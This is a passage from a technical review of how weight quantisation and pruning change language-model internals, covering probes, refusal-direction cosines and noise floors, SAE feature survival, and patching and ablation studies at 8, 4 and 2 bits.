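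The study also shows why every version has to be tested on the same text. When the 4-bit model wrote its own replies, its activations moved by 0.53 along a direction associated with distress. On identical text they moved by only 0.14 along that direction, and by as much as 0.18 along some random directions. Most of the movement therefore came from differences in the text. The frustration ratings of the 4-bit model's replies also rose, but about half of that rise was associated with longer and more repetitive replies. The author had planned a test for cases in which the activations changed but the behaviour didn't, or the reverse, and found none at 8 or 4 bits. That test compared measurements without intervening on the model, so it can't show whether the model's causal use of these features changed.

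### A readable property that the output barely reveals

Activations also carry information about quantisation. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, ran 3,000 questions through 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained a linear classifier to identify the version from its activation at the last token of the question. At the embedding layer, which they had not quantised, the classifier did no better than the chance level of 33%. Immediately after the first quantised layer it was right nearly 100% of the time, and it stayed above 80% in the last third of the layers.

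The models' written answers contained little information about bit-width. The researchers passed each version's answers through the 16-bit model and trained a classifier on the resulting activations. The classifier got just under 40% right, and did somewhat better on 4-bit answers, identifying 47.6% of them for Gemma-3-27B. Models trained to compare answers from all three versions side by side could pick out the 4-bit answer more than 85% of the time, but still confused 8-bit with 16-bit answers. The models also failed to give their own bit-width when asked directly, in 240 different wordings.

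A classifier can detect quantisation almost perfectly even though frozen probes hardly react to it, probably because the rounded weights are the same for every prompt and so can push all the activations slightly in the same direction. Suppose rounding shifts each of 4,096 coordinates by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the noise in each coordinate is independent. The total shift is then $0.1 \times \sqrt{4096} = 6.4$ standard deviations, and a classifier that measures activations along that direction can tell the original and quantised models apart with 99.9% accuracy. Along a random direction, however, the typical shift is only 0.1 standard deviations, which would make no visible difference to the probe in the earlier toy model, whose two groups lie at 3 and −3.

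Probes can read the bit-width, but the model's behaviour hardly reveals it. This isn't a dissociation as defined earlier, because the full-precision model didn't use this information, so there was no use for quantisation to reduce. Ordinary training does little to reward a model for reporting the precision of its weights.

Izawa and colleagues then trained a single LoRA adapter, shared by all three versions of a model, to answer questions about bit-width. Its accuracy on new wordings passed 90% within about 600 training steps and later reached 100%. When they repeated the training with three identical 16-bit models, accuracy stayed at chance, so the adapter must have been using differences in the activations. But it had not learned to recognise low precision in general. An adapter trained on GPTQ models labelled 8-bit AWQ and round-to-nearest models as 16-bit, and it did badly even on GPTQ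 models with a different group size. The first classifier may likewise have learned to detect the effects of one quantisation method rather than bit-width itself.

### Using probes to decide which layers keep more bits

Probes that show where a model's features are easiest to read might also show which layers need the most bits. Another forum author tested this on BERT, with probes at every layer for parts of speech, phrase boundaries and named entities. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 4 for the first two and at layer 5 for named entities. The author used the probe results to choose which layers got 8 bits and gave the rest 2, for an average of 5. On three datasets not used to make that choice, the model kept 99% to 100% of its full-precision accuracy. It kept only 16% to 41% when every layer had the same number of bits, and 2% to 41% when the 8-bit and 2-bit layers were swapped.

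The author found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers. Accuracy peaked at layer 4 for phrases, layer 8 for parts of speech and layer 11 for named entities, and rounding the layers after a peak did not damage that property. The author concludes that 25 to 32 of the layers can be compressed without harm, depending on the property.

But this last finding follows from measuring damage with a probe at the peak layer. Rounding layer 12 cannot change the activations at layer 11, but the model may still need layer 12 to produce its output.

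The results on new datasets may have the same weakness. BERT does not predict these labels itself, so the accuracies probably come from probes as well. If the layers are equal in size, an average of 5 bits means half of BERT's 12 layers kept 8 bits. The probes may have been reading activations from those 8-bit layers.

The uniform baseline also seems weaker than expected, perhaps because the rounding method was so simple. When Izawa and colleagues applied GPTQ at 4 bits with a group size of 128, their four models lost at most 4.3 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. With round-to-nearest at the same bit-width and group size, one of them, Qwen3-32B, lost 43.3 points. A better rounding method might therefore have removed much of the advantage of choosing layers with probes.

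The experiment supports the narrower claim that a feature stays readable if the layers that build it keep enough bits. To show that the most readable layers are also the most important to the model, someone would have to round the other layers and measure the model's own predictions. The experiment used only one random seed, and the author doubts that the method would work for general-knowledge questions, which don't depend on one easily identified feature.

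### Below 4 bits

There is very little evidence from trained probes below 4 bits. The 3-bit results above come only from frozen probes, on a model that had largely stopped working. At 2 bits, Zhou and colleagues found no sign of the correct answer to factual questions at any layer of Llama-3.1-8B. However, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output weights to an activation to get word probabilities. It detects only information that is already in the form the output uses, so a retrained probe might find more.

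In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) evaluated models at 4 and 2 bits. They concluded from layer-wise probes that quantised models still represent truth internally, but this general conclusion does not distinguish between 4-bit and 2-bit models.

The missing experiment would apply both frozen and retrained probes to the same model at 4, 3 and 2 bits. The model should still work reasonably well at the lowest bit-width, because poor probe accuracy in a collapsed model would reveal little about any particular feature. Suitable models exist. In tests by Fu and colleagues, a 2-bit version of Llama-3.1-70B judged 97.2% of simple statements correctly, compared with 98.0% for the original. One 2-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 68.5%, down from 97.2%.

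## Whether features keep their direction and their activation pattern

Frozen probes mostly keep working at 8 and 4 bits, but they can tolerate a lot of rotation, as in the toy model. To check whether features have changed, researchers compare either their directions or the activations of individual SAE features before and after quantisation. Both comparisons give a score near 1 when little has changed, but a lower score doesn't always mean that the feature is gone.

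### How closely two estimates of one direction agree

The usual way to compare two directions $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It ignores length, so it can't detect a feature that has only shrunk.

A difference-in-means direction is estimated from a limited number of examples, so another sample would give a slightly different direction. Two estimates from the same unchanged model therefore have a cosine similarity below 1. Varshney calls the expected similarity between them the noise floor.

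To derive it, suppose a researcher has $n$ harmful and $n$ harmless prompts, splits each set in half, and computes one direction from each half. The derivation needs four more symbols:

- $d$ is the number of coordinates in an activation.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each coordinate within a class.
- $\delta$ is the distance between the true means of the two classes.
- $\rho = \delta/\sigma$ is that distance in units of the standard deviation.

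The average of $n/2$ activations has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$ in each coordinate. Subtracting one such average from another adds their variances, which gives $4\sigma^2/n$. Each estimate is therefore the true direction, of length $\delta$, plus an error whose expected squared length over all $d$ coordinates is $4d\sigma^2/n$. The errors of the two halves are independent and average to zero, so the expected dot product of the two estimates is just $\delta^2$. The expected squared length of each estimate is $\delta^2 + 4d\sigma^2/n$. Dividing the first by the second gives

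$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + 4d\sigma^2/n} = \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

The formula is approximate because it divides one average by another instead of averaging the ratio. In Varshney's simulations of eleven settings, it was off by at most 0.0015.

For example, if $n = 89$, $\rho = 61.33$ and $d = 1536$, then $\kappa$ is $89 \times 61.33^2 / 1536 = 217.9$ and the expected cosine is $1/(1 + 4/217.9) = 0.982$. Two estimates of the same direction would typically lie about 11 degrees apart.

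Varshney measured $\rho$ in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, and found values between 33 and 61 at six layers. The values are large because $\rho$ combines the separation along all 1,536 coordinates. The highest is about 1.6 standard deviations per coordinate. A feature that separates the classes less well has a much lower floor. If $\rho$ were 3, with 512 prompts per class and 4,096 coordinates, the expected cosine between the two halves would be only 0.22.

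### The refusal direction at 8 and 4 bits

Varshney then tested whether quantisation changes the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, which other researchers use to steer refusals. He computed this direction from 89 prompts per class in the full-precision Qwen model, rounded the weights in groups, each with its own scale, and computed it again from the same prompts.

| Bit-width | Cosine with the full-precision direction | Cosine between two halves of the data, within the quantised model |
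|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9999 | 0.9827 |
| 4 | 0.9647 | 0.9803 |

The last column averages 200 random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. Varshney counts a direction as rotated if its cosine with the full-precision direction is more than two standard deviations below that average. At 4 bits, the direction rotated by about 15 degrees, which puts its cosine below the cut-off of 0.9699. At 8 bits, he detected no rotation.

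The cut-off comes from splitting the data within the 4-bit model, because a 4-bit direction could differ from the original just by being a noisier estimate. Rounding changes the activations by a different amount for each prompt. Subtracting one class mean from the other cancels the part of the change that is the same for every prompt, but the part that varies remains as noise that only the quantised model has. If the two halves had a cosine of only 0.96, this noise could have explained the result. Their cosine was 0.9803, close to the 0.9825 between halves at full precision.

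The test is also strict, because each half has only about 44 prompts per class, whereas the comparison between precisions uses the same 89 at both precisions. By the same derivation, even two non-overlapping samples of 89 prompts per class would have an expected cosine of about 0.991, and the 4-bit value is far below that.

The direction probably survived at 8 bits, although Varshney does not claim this, because his rule can't detect a drop smaller than about 0.01. The directions before and after quantisation differ by less than one degree, and sampling error makes up only about 1% of the squared length of either estimate, which is too little to hide a large rotation.

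The 4-bit rotation is real but probably has little effect. If a later layer still reads the original direction, turning a feature by 15 degrees reduces its push by less than 4%, from 3 to 2.9 in the toy model. Varshney also measured how far activations extend along the original direction, and found 93% of the full-precision value at 4 bits and 101% at 8 bits. Losses of this size would hardly affect a frozen probe, which fits the results in the last section. However, the rotation test comes from a single-author preprint and covers only one model and one pair of prompt sets.

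The rounding method probably matters as much as the number of bits. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) rounded stored activations rather than weights and compared difference-in-means directions before and after rounding.

| Task | 4 bits, one scale per token | 4 bits, each coordinate standardised first | Two halves of the data, no rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.790 | 1.0000 | 0.9995 |
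| Sentiment | 0.876 | 0.9999 | 0.9851 |

With one scale per token, a few very large coordinates make the rounding coarse for all the others, just as a large weight does within its group. Standardising each coordinate removes the problem at the same bit-width. The last column also shows how much the noise floor depends on the feature. A cosine of 0.99 would be within the noise for sentiment but would indicate a clear rotation for news topic.

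### Why a cosine of 0.996 needs its sample size

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) reported a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of a full-precision and a quantised model. Varshney points out that they did not say how many prompts they used to calculate it.

Their model, Llama-2-7B, has 4,096 coordinates, and nobody has published its $\rho$. Varshney therefore calculated the noise floor twice, first assuming that $\rho$ is the same as in Qwen, then assuming that the separation per coordinate is the same, which makes $\rho$ about 100.

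| Prompts per class | Noise floor if $\rho$ is the same | Noise floor if separation per coordinate is the same |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.958 | 0.984 |
| 256 | 0.983 | 0.994 |
| 512 | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| 1,024 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

The two directions agree better than directions computed from two halves of the data would if the researchers used 100 prompts per class, but no better, and perhaps slightly worse, if they used 1,024.

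A small sample can also hide a change of direction when both estimates come from the same prompts, because the estimates then share most of their sampling error. Suppose quantisation turns the true direction by 90 degrees, from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). If the sample is so small that both estimates contain the same error of (0, 0, 10), the researcher compares (1, 0, 10) with (0, 1, 10) and gets a cosine of 0.99. A reader who knows $n$ and $\rho$ can rule this out, as in the 8-bit test above. Varshney recommends reporting $\kappa$ with every such cosine.

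None of this suggests that the refusal direction moved in Llama-2-7B. It means that 0.996 alone can't settle the matter.

### SAE features from 8 bits to 4 bits

Researchers can follow one chosen feature with a difference in means, or thousands at once with an SAE. Duan used SAEs to study how features change as the bit-width falls in two models, Pythia-70M at layer 4 and Gemma-2-2B at layer 12. Each SAE was a published one that other researchers had trained on the full-precision model.

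Both versions of a model process the same tokens (200,000 for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma) and share one SAE, so each feature has two lists of activations, paired token by token. Duan calculated the Pearson correlation between the lists, which is 1 if one is an exact scaled and shifted copy of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. He classes a feature as surviving if the correlation is above 0.9, degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it is below 0.5. He counted only features that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens in the full-precision model, which left 5,688 in Pythia and 7,144 in Gemma.

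Suppose a feature has the values 0, 0, 4 and 2 on four tokens. If the quantised model gives 0, 0, 2 and 1, the correlation is still 1, although the feature has lost half its strength. If it gives 0, 2, 3 and 1, the correlation is 0.67 and the feature counts as degraded. The correlation therefore tracks where a feature fires, but not its overall strength.

| Bit-width | Pythia-70M: features that survive | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: features that survive | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity |
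|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improves even though nearly a fifth of its features fail the test. When Duan scored the text with a longer context, perplexity improved at both 7 and 6 bits, although only about half of the features survive at 6 bits.

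Most features that fail at 6 or 7 bits are degraded rather than damaged. In Gemma at 6 bits, 48.7% of features are degraded and none are damaged. Damage becomes common only at the lowest bit-width, where it affects 37.7% of features in Pythia and 54.7% in Gemma.

The measurement is stable. Comparing the full-precision model with itself gives a correlation of 1 for every feature, and the share of Pythia's features that survive at 6 bits stayed between 63.0% and 64.4% in three random subsets of the tokens. However, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the share from 62.4% to 80.1%, and a threshold of 0.95 reduces it to 44.4%.

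Feature survival depends even more on the layer. Duan repeated the Pythia test at layer 2 and concluded that his result is not specific to one layer. Survival falls at both layers as bit-width decreases, but by very different amounts. At 6 bits, 99.95% of features survive at layer 2, compared with 62.4% at layer 4. At 5 bits, the figures are 94.7% and 38.0%. Errors from two more layers have accumulated in the residual stream by layer 4, which may explain some of the gap, but the two layers also have different SAEs.

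The 4-bit results probably overstate the effect of quantisation in the 4-bit models people actually use. Duan used plain round-to-nearest with one scale per output channel (a whole row of the weight matrix), which nearly quintupled Pythia's perplexity. NF4, GPTQ and AWQ usually do far less damage at 4 bits, but Duan did not run this test on them.

### Which features survive

Duan could predict which features would survive at 6 bits using only measurements of the full-precision model. His predictors were four statistics for each feature: how rarely it fires, its average activation, its highest activation, and the ratio of the highest to the average. A logistic regression on these statistics distinguished surviving features from the others with an AUC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma, tested on features held out from training.

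A feature's highest activation was the best single predictor of whether it survived. In Gemma, 5% of the features in the lowest quarter by this measure survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. In Pythia, the figures were 13% and 96%.

Duan's explanation is that every feature has to stand out from the noise that rounding adds. If the noise is independent of the feature, the correlation is

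$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + N/S}}$$

where $S$ is the variance of the feature's activation and $N$ is the variance of the noise. A feature with a standard deviation of 3 and noise of 1 has a correlation of 0.95 and survives. A feature with a standard deviation of 1 and the same noise has a correlation of 0.71 and doesn't. The threshold of 0.9 corresponds to noise with about 23% of the feature's variance.

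The regression weights are less informative than the AUC. Rarity has the largest weight, but the logarithm of the ratio equals the logarithm of the highest activation minus the logarithm of the average activation. Three of the four predictors are therefore linearly dependent, and the regression could divide the weight among them in many ways.

Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, affects mostly the same features as rounding. Duan removed the smallest 17.5% of weights in Pythia and 16.25% in Gemma, because this raised perplexity about as much as 6-bit rounding. The number of features that failed under both methods, divided by the number that failed under at least one, was 0.86 for Pythia and 0.79 for Gemma. The Gemma figure is as high as it could be, given that pruning made 61.4% of the features fail and rounding only 48.7%, so practically every feature that failed under rounding also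 failed under pruning. This fits the noise explanation, since a weak feature would suffer from almost any disturbance. We can therefore probably learn little about quantisation in particular from the list of failed features.

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó found that rare features survive pruning better than frequent ones. They trained new SAEs on original and pruned versions of three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, then paired features that had similar directions. After they removed the smallest 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features still had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth.

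The training procedure may account for part of this difference. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features. An SAE for a lightly pruned model often shared 50% to 80% of its features with the SAE for the original model, so these two SAEs probably started from the same random weights. A feature that rarely fires gets little training and may stay close to that common starting point, which would produce a match regardless of how pruning affected the model. Duan avoided this problem by training no new SAE, and also found that frequently firing features fail more often, under both rounding and pruning.

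### Moved features and lost features

A low correlation shows that the old SAE no longer gives the same reading, but the feature may still be there. Suppose an SAE reads feature A from the first coordinate and feature B from the second. Quantisation leaves A unchanged but turns B's direction by 30 degrees towards A's, so the first coordinate now contains A plus half of B. If A and B vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between the old and new readings of A is $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.25} = 0.894$. A therefore fails Duan's test even though quantisation did not change it, and a new SAE could read both features perfectly.

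One remedy is to train a new SAE on the compressed model's activations and check whether it finds the same features, much as one might retrain a probe. Yeung's experiments show why the results are hard to interpret. Yeung compressed 32-bit activations from GPT-2, an older and smaller model, then tested both the original SAE and a new one. Yeung counted a feature as found again if its correlation with some feature in the new SAE was above 0.9.

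| Change to the stored activations | Original SAE: features above 0.9 | New SAE: features found again |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded to 16 bits | 100.0% | 59.3% |
| Rounded to 4 bits, after standardising and rotating the coordinates | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Rounded to 4 bits, one scale per token | 36.7% | 16.0% |
| None, but a new random seed for training | not applicable | 23.0% |

Rounding to 16 bits hardly changes the activations, yet about 40% of the features have no match in the new SAE. When Yeung changed only one value in a million, by the smallest possible 32-bit step, just 70.5% of the features had a match. Lowering the matching threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 raised this to 89.8%, so most of the missing features had only shifted. SAE training evidently magnifies tiny differences in its data, and retraining alone would make almost any compression look destructive.

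The coarsest 4-bit rounding, by contrast, preserved fewer features than a change of seed did, and the original SAE also failed on most of them. Because both tests agree, the rounding probably removed some information.

Yeung's percentages don't carry over to weight quantisation, because Yeung compressed stored activations, not the model's weights. The lesson about method still applies, so anyone who retrains an SAE on a quantised model needs to know how many features would go missing even without quantisation. A test that takes less compute might be to map the quantised model's activations back to the original's, as Duan did with fine-tuned models to repair his monitors. If a feature's correlation then returned to nearly 1, the feature had probably moved rather than vanished.

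Until someone does this, Duan's survival figures are best read as showing how far an existing SAE can be trusted on a quantised model, which is useful to anyone who plans to reuse one. They are not a count of the features the model has lost.

### Reusing an SAE on a compressed model

Two other studies give more support for reusing an old SAE. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned half of the weights in the attention and MLP modules of Gemma-2-2B using Wanda, which removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input size. They then applied both the original SAE and a newly trained one to the pruned model.

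At layer 12 of the residual stream, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the activations, nearly as much as the new one (88.3%). Replacing the activations with the original SAE's reconstruction disturbed the model's output only about half as much as replacing them with the new SAE's reconstruction.

They also tested interventions with RAVEL, a benchmark that uses SAE features to change one attribute in the model's answer, such as a city's country, and checks that other attributes stay the same. The new SAE scored higher on all three attributes of cities (e.g. 0.64 against 0.58 for country), while the original scored higher on all three attributes of Nobel prize winners (e.g. 0.79 against 0.63 for birth country). The original SAE seems to have a much bigger advantage for MLP outputs. However, the model's loss without any SAE is 5.06 in the MLP results and 3.13 in the others,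 so the comparison may not be fair.

RAVEL tests how changing features affects the output, so it gives some evidence about causal use. But Gupte and colleagues ran every test on the pruned model and did not report how well the original SAE's interventions worked before pruning, so we can't tell whether the features lost any influence. They left quantisation to future work.

In the forum post *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, an independent author applied published SAEs to 8-bit and NF4 quantised versions of two Gemma 3 models and measured how much of the variance in the activations the SAEs failed to reconstruct.

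| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits (NF4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0035 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0042 | 0.0041 | 0.0044 |

The SAE's reconstruction error hardly changes after quantisation. Quantisation shifted the activations by 1.10 to 1.87 times the SAE's reconstruction error on the original model, so the shift was large enough to detect.

However, an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when quantisation has changed the features a lot. Suppose an SAE has two features, one along each coordinate. If quantisation changes an activation from (3, 1) to (2, 2), the SAE reconstructs both perfectly, but the first feature's activation has fallen by a third and the second's has doubled. The forum author similarly calls low reconstruction error a prerequisite for finding features rather than proof that they are intact.

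Other experiments suggest that reconstruction error is a weak check. Across Yeung's milder forms of compression, the share of unexplained variance stayed between 0.1355 and 0.1361, while the share of features that a new SAE found again fell from 60.6% to 37.6%. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with ones in which part of the network stayed frozen at random values. The partly random SAEs explained less variance, but the model's loss rose no more with their reconstructions than with those of the fully trained SAEs.

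Borobia and colleagues applied a published SAE to Gemma 3 1B after removing half of the model's weights with Wanda. The pruning raised the model's perplexity from 64 to 34,020, so it barely worked as a language model. The unexplained variance rose only from 0.011 to 0.024, and they concluded that the SAE was still usable. Since reconstruction error stayed low even in this broken model, a low error is weak evidence that a working model has kept its features.

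The forum results are therefore compatible with Duan's. An SAE may reconstruct the activations of an NF4 model accurately even though many of its features fire on different tokens than in the unquantised model. NF4 may also preserve most features, since it rounds less coarsely than Duan's method. Measuring per-feature correlations on the same NF4 models would show which is the case.

### Survival and causal importance

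Cosines, correlations and reconstruction errors don't measure causal use, because they are calculated from the activations at one point in the model, without using its output. In the toy model, quantisation weakened only the later layer's response, so none of the three would have changed.

Survival might still be an indirect clue if the features that survive compression are also the ones that matter most to the output. Borobia and colleagues tested this on their pruned models. They took the 100 features that matched best between the original and pruned models, and the 100 that matched worst. They then set each feature to zero, one at a time, on 64 prompts and measured the effect on the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

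| Model | Version | Effect of removing a well-matched feature | Effect of removing a poorly matched feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Original | 0.695 | 0.696 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% pruned | 0.268 | 0.266 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 0.907 | 0.896 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% pruned | 0.684 | 0.686 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Original | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30% pruned | 0.565 | 0.566 |

The two groups never differ by more than 1.2%, and Borobia and colleagues conclude that survival does not predict causal importance.

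The numbers are so similar that the ablation itself may have had almost no effect. To remove a feature, the researchers encoded the activation with the SAE, set the feature to zero, and put the decoded result back into the model. This also discards whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, which was 37% of the variance for Gemma 3 and 41% for Gemma 2. If they compared the output with that of the untouched model, as their description suggests, every measurement includes this error, which could easily be larger than the effect of removing the feature. Gupte and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.11 from reconstruction alone, at the same layer of a pruned Gemma 2 2B, with an SAE that left only 13% of the variance unexplained. Removing one feature, by contrast, usually changes nothing at a given token, because only 64 of the 9,216 features in the Gemma 3 SAE are active at any one token.

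The experiment therefore provides no evidence that surviving features matter more, but it would probably have missed a real difference. A fairer test would compare the output after each ablation with the output from the full SAE reconstruction, so that only the removed feature differs.

The same flaw affects the comparison between the original and pruned models. In Gemma 3 1B, the measured effect of removing a feature fell from 0.695 to 0.268 after pruning. Borobia and colleagues suggest that the pruned model spreads information over more features. But pruning also raised the model's perplexity from 64 to 822, and the drop may instead come from the pruned model responding differently to the reconstruction error. In Llama, whose perplexity rose only from 17.7 to 20.9, the effect increased slightly.

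## Patching and ablation at 4 bits and at 2 bits

Zhou and colleagues tested causal use directly in quantised models by patching and zeroing activations while the models recalled facts such as the capital of a country. Their study appeared in peer-reviewed conference proceedings in July 2026.

### The facts that a 4-bit model loses

The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model, quantised with GPTQ at a group size of 128. The facts cover 39 relations, including capitals, citizenship and professions. Each prompt is an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of France is", and the model predicts the next word.

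The full-precision model got 7,777 facts right, and the 4-bit model got 2,116 of those (27%) wrong. Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each lost about 12%. These figures overstate the net damage because they leave out any facts that only the 4-bit model gets right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama's accuracy fell only from 63.4% to 61.4% at 4 bits. At 2 bits it fell to 24.2%, which is no better than guessing among four options.

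Many of the facts lost at 4 bits seem to be near misses, since the right answer usually stays among the few most probable words even when it drops from first place. Which facts the model loses also depends on the rounding method. Zhou and colleagues found that a 4-bit AWQ model got 28.2% of the 2,116 facts lost with 4-bit GPTQ right, and even a 3-bit AWQ model got 18.0% right. At 2 bits, the right answer falls thousands of places in the ranking and the model produces common words such as "the".

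### Reading the answer at each layer

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to see whether the right answer appears inside the model before the last layer. A transformer normally computes word probabilities only from its final state. It rescales the state, multiplies it by an output matrix $U$ to get one score (a logit) per word in its vocabulary, and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. The logit lens applies the same steps to the state $h_\ell$ after an earlier layer $\ell$:

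$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Suppose a state has three coordinates and the vocabulary has two words. The row of $U$ for "Paris" is (1, 0, 0) and the row for "London" is (0, 1, 0). Ignoring the rescaling, the state (2, 1, 0) gives logits of 2 and 1, so the lens assigns "Paris" a probability of 73%. The state (1, 1, 3) gives 50%, even if the third coordinate is always 3 for France and −3 for Britain. A trained probe could use that coordinate to identify the country perfectly, but it doesn't affect the lens's output because the third entry of both rows of $U$ is 0.

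At 8 bits, the lens gives almost the same result as at full precision. At 4 bits, for facts the model still recalls, the probability of the right answer rises through the layers much as it does in the original. For facts it no longer recalls, the probability still rises in the middle and late layers, but more slowly and to a lower level, and a different word ends up most probable. At 2 bits, the probability of the right answer stays near zero at every layer, and the answer ranks in the tens of thousands.

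### Patching in full-precision activations

Earlier work by Meng and colleagues found that models retrieve facts about a subject at the subject's last token, such as "France" in the example above. Attention then has to carry the information to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

Zhou and colleagues ran each lost fact through both models and copied the residual stream vector at one layer and one position from the full-precision model into the quantised one. (The experiment patches whole states, while *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) patches individual attention heads in models with quantised activations.)

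In the 4-bit model, patching the last subject token in the early layers raised the probability of the right answer by about 0.2 on average. The later layers can therefore still turn a good representation of the subject into the answer. In the 2-bit model, patching the subject had almost no effect, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the path from the subject to the answer is broken.

The 2-bit result alone doesn't prove this, because the patch repairs only one position. The 2-bit model may also have lost the relation "capital of", without which even an intact path could not produce "Paris".

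A second experiment by Zhou and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping the first 15 to 28 layers at 8 or 4 bits and rounding only the later ones to 2 bits, so that the 2-bit layers receive good activations at every position. The 2-bit layers failed even with good input. The cosine similarity between the model's state and the full-precision state was above 0.9 up to the first 2-bit layer, then collapsed immediately.

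However, a low cosine doesn't show that the information is gone. Layers only add to the residual stream, so a bad update can make a feature a much smaller part of the state without erasing it. If the state (3, 0) receives an update of (0, 30), its cosine with the original falls to 0.10, but its first coordinate is still 3. A probe could read the feature as well as before, provided the update doesn't also add noise to that coordinate. But the next layer reads a rescaled state in which the feature is a tenth of its former size. Decodability and causal use would then dissociate, but Zhou and colleagues did not train probes to check for this.

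### Setting activations to zero

To test which states are necessary, Zhou and colleagues set one state at a time to zero and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell.

The largest average fall was about 0.40 in the full-precision model and about 0.12 in the 4-bit model, at the same position and in the same layers. In the 2-bit model, no state had a measurable effect. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the 4-bit model still relies on the same states, although they are less precise, while the 2-bit model no longer depends on any identifiable states.

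The locations at 4 bits support the first claim. The sizes are harder to interpret, because the probability of an answer can't fall much if it is already low. Suppose a feature always adds 3 to the margin between the right answer and a rival, while the rival's own push varies:

| Rival's push | Margin with the feature | Margin without it | Probability with the feature | Probability without it | Fall |
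|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| 4 | −1 | −4 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 11 | −8 | −11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Causal use measured by the margin is 3 in every row, but the fall in probability shrinks from 0.61 to almost nothing. The 4-bit model gets every fact in this test wrong, so the right answer starts at a lower probability than at full precision. At 2 bits it starts near zero, so zeroing could not have visibly lowered it, whatever the model was using. The patching test doesn't have this problem because the probability had plenty of room to rise.

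Measuring margins instead would show whether causal use really fell at 4 bits. Zeroing a state removes far more than one feature, unlike ablating or steering along a single direction, so even that result would concern everything the model stores at that position.

### Attention, gates and subspaces

Zhou and colleagues also compared the inner workings of the quantised models with those of the original, without intervening. The table gives their results for Llama on the lost facts.

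| Measurement | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of attention over tokens | Slightly wider than at full precision | Wide in all layers |
| MLP gates whose input changes sign | Few | More than 30% |
| Overlap between the most active 1% of MLP neurons and the original's | High | About 0.1 |
| Cosine between the MLP's output and the original's | About 0.8 | Near 0 |
| Similarity of the 50 main activation directions | Above 0.8 | Near 0 |
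| Alignment of the error with the original's main directions | About 0.3 | About 0.8 |

Normalised entropy measures how widely attention is spread, from 0, when all attention goes to one token, to 1, when every token gets the same share. With AWQ at 2 bits, it exceeded 0.80 in the middle and late layers, so attention hardly favoured any token over the others.

Each MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two numbers, one of which comes from a gate. The gate is close to zero when its input is clearly negative, so the neuron contributes little, and it lets the neuron's signal through when the input is positive. A change of sign can therefore switch a neuron on or off by mistake. With AWQ at 2 bits, nearly 80% of gates in the middle layers changed sign. Random signs would disagree with the original only about half the time, so the errors must systematically push many gates the wrong way. The overlap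 of 0.1 means that the quantised model shares only about 18% of its most active neurons with the original.

Zhou and colleagues took the 50 directions that account for most of the activations' size in each model and calculated how much the spaces spanned by the two sets overlap. The score is 1 for identical subspaces and would be about 0.01 for unrelated ones in Llama's 4,096 dimensions.

They interpret the last row as a sign that the 2-bit error directly interferes with the model's main features, whereas the 4-bit error resembles random noise. But the error is the quantised activation minus the original one, so if the two are unrelated, the error contains the whole original with its sign reversed and automatically lines up with the original's main directions. The figure of 0.8 is therefore a result of the collapse and doesn't explain it. The 4-bit error isn't entirely random, since 0.3 is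 far above what unrelated directions would give.

### Two failure modes and their repair

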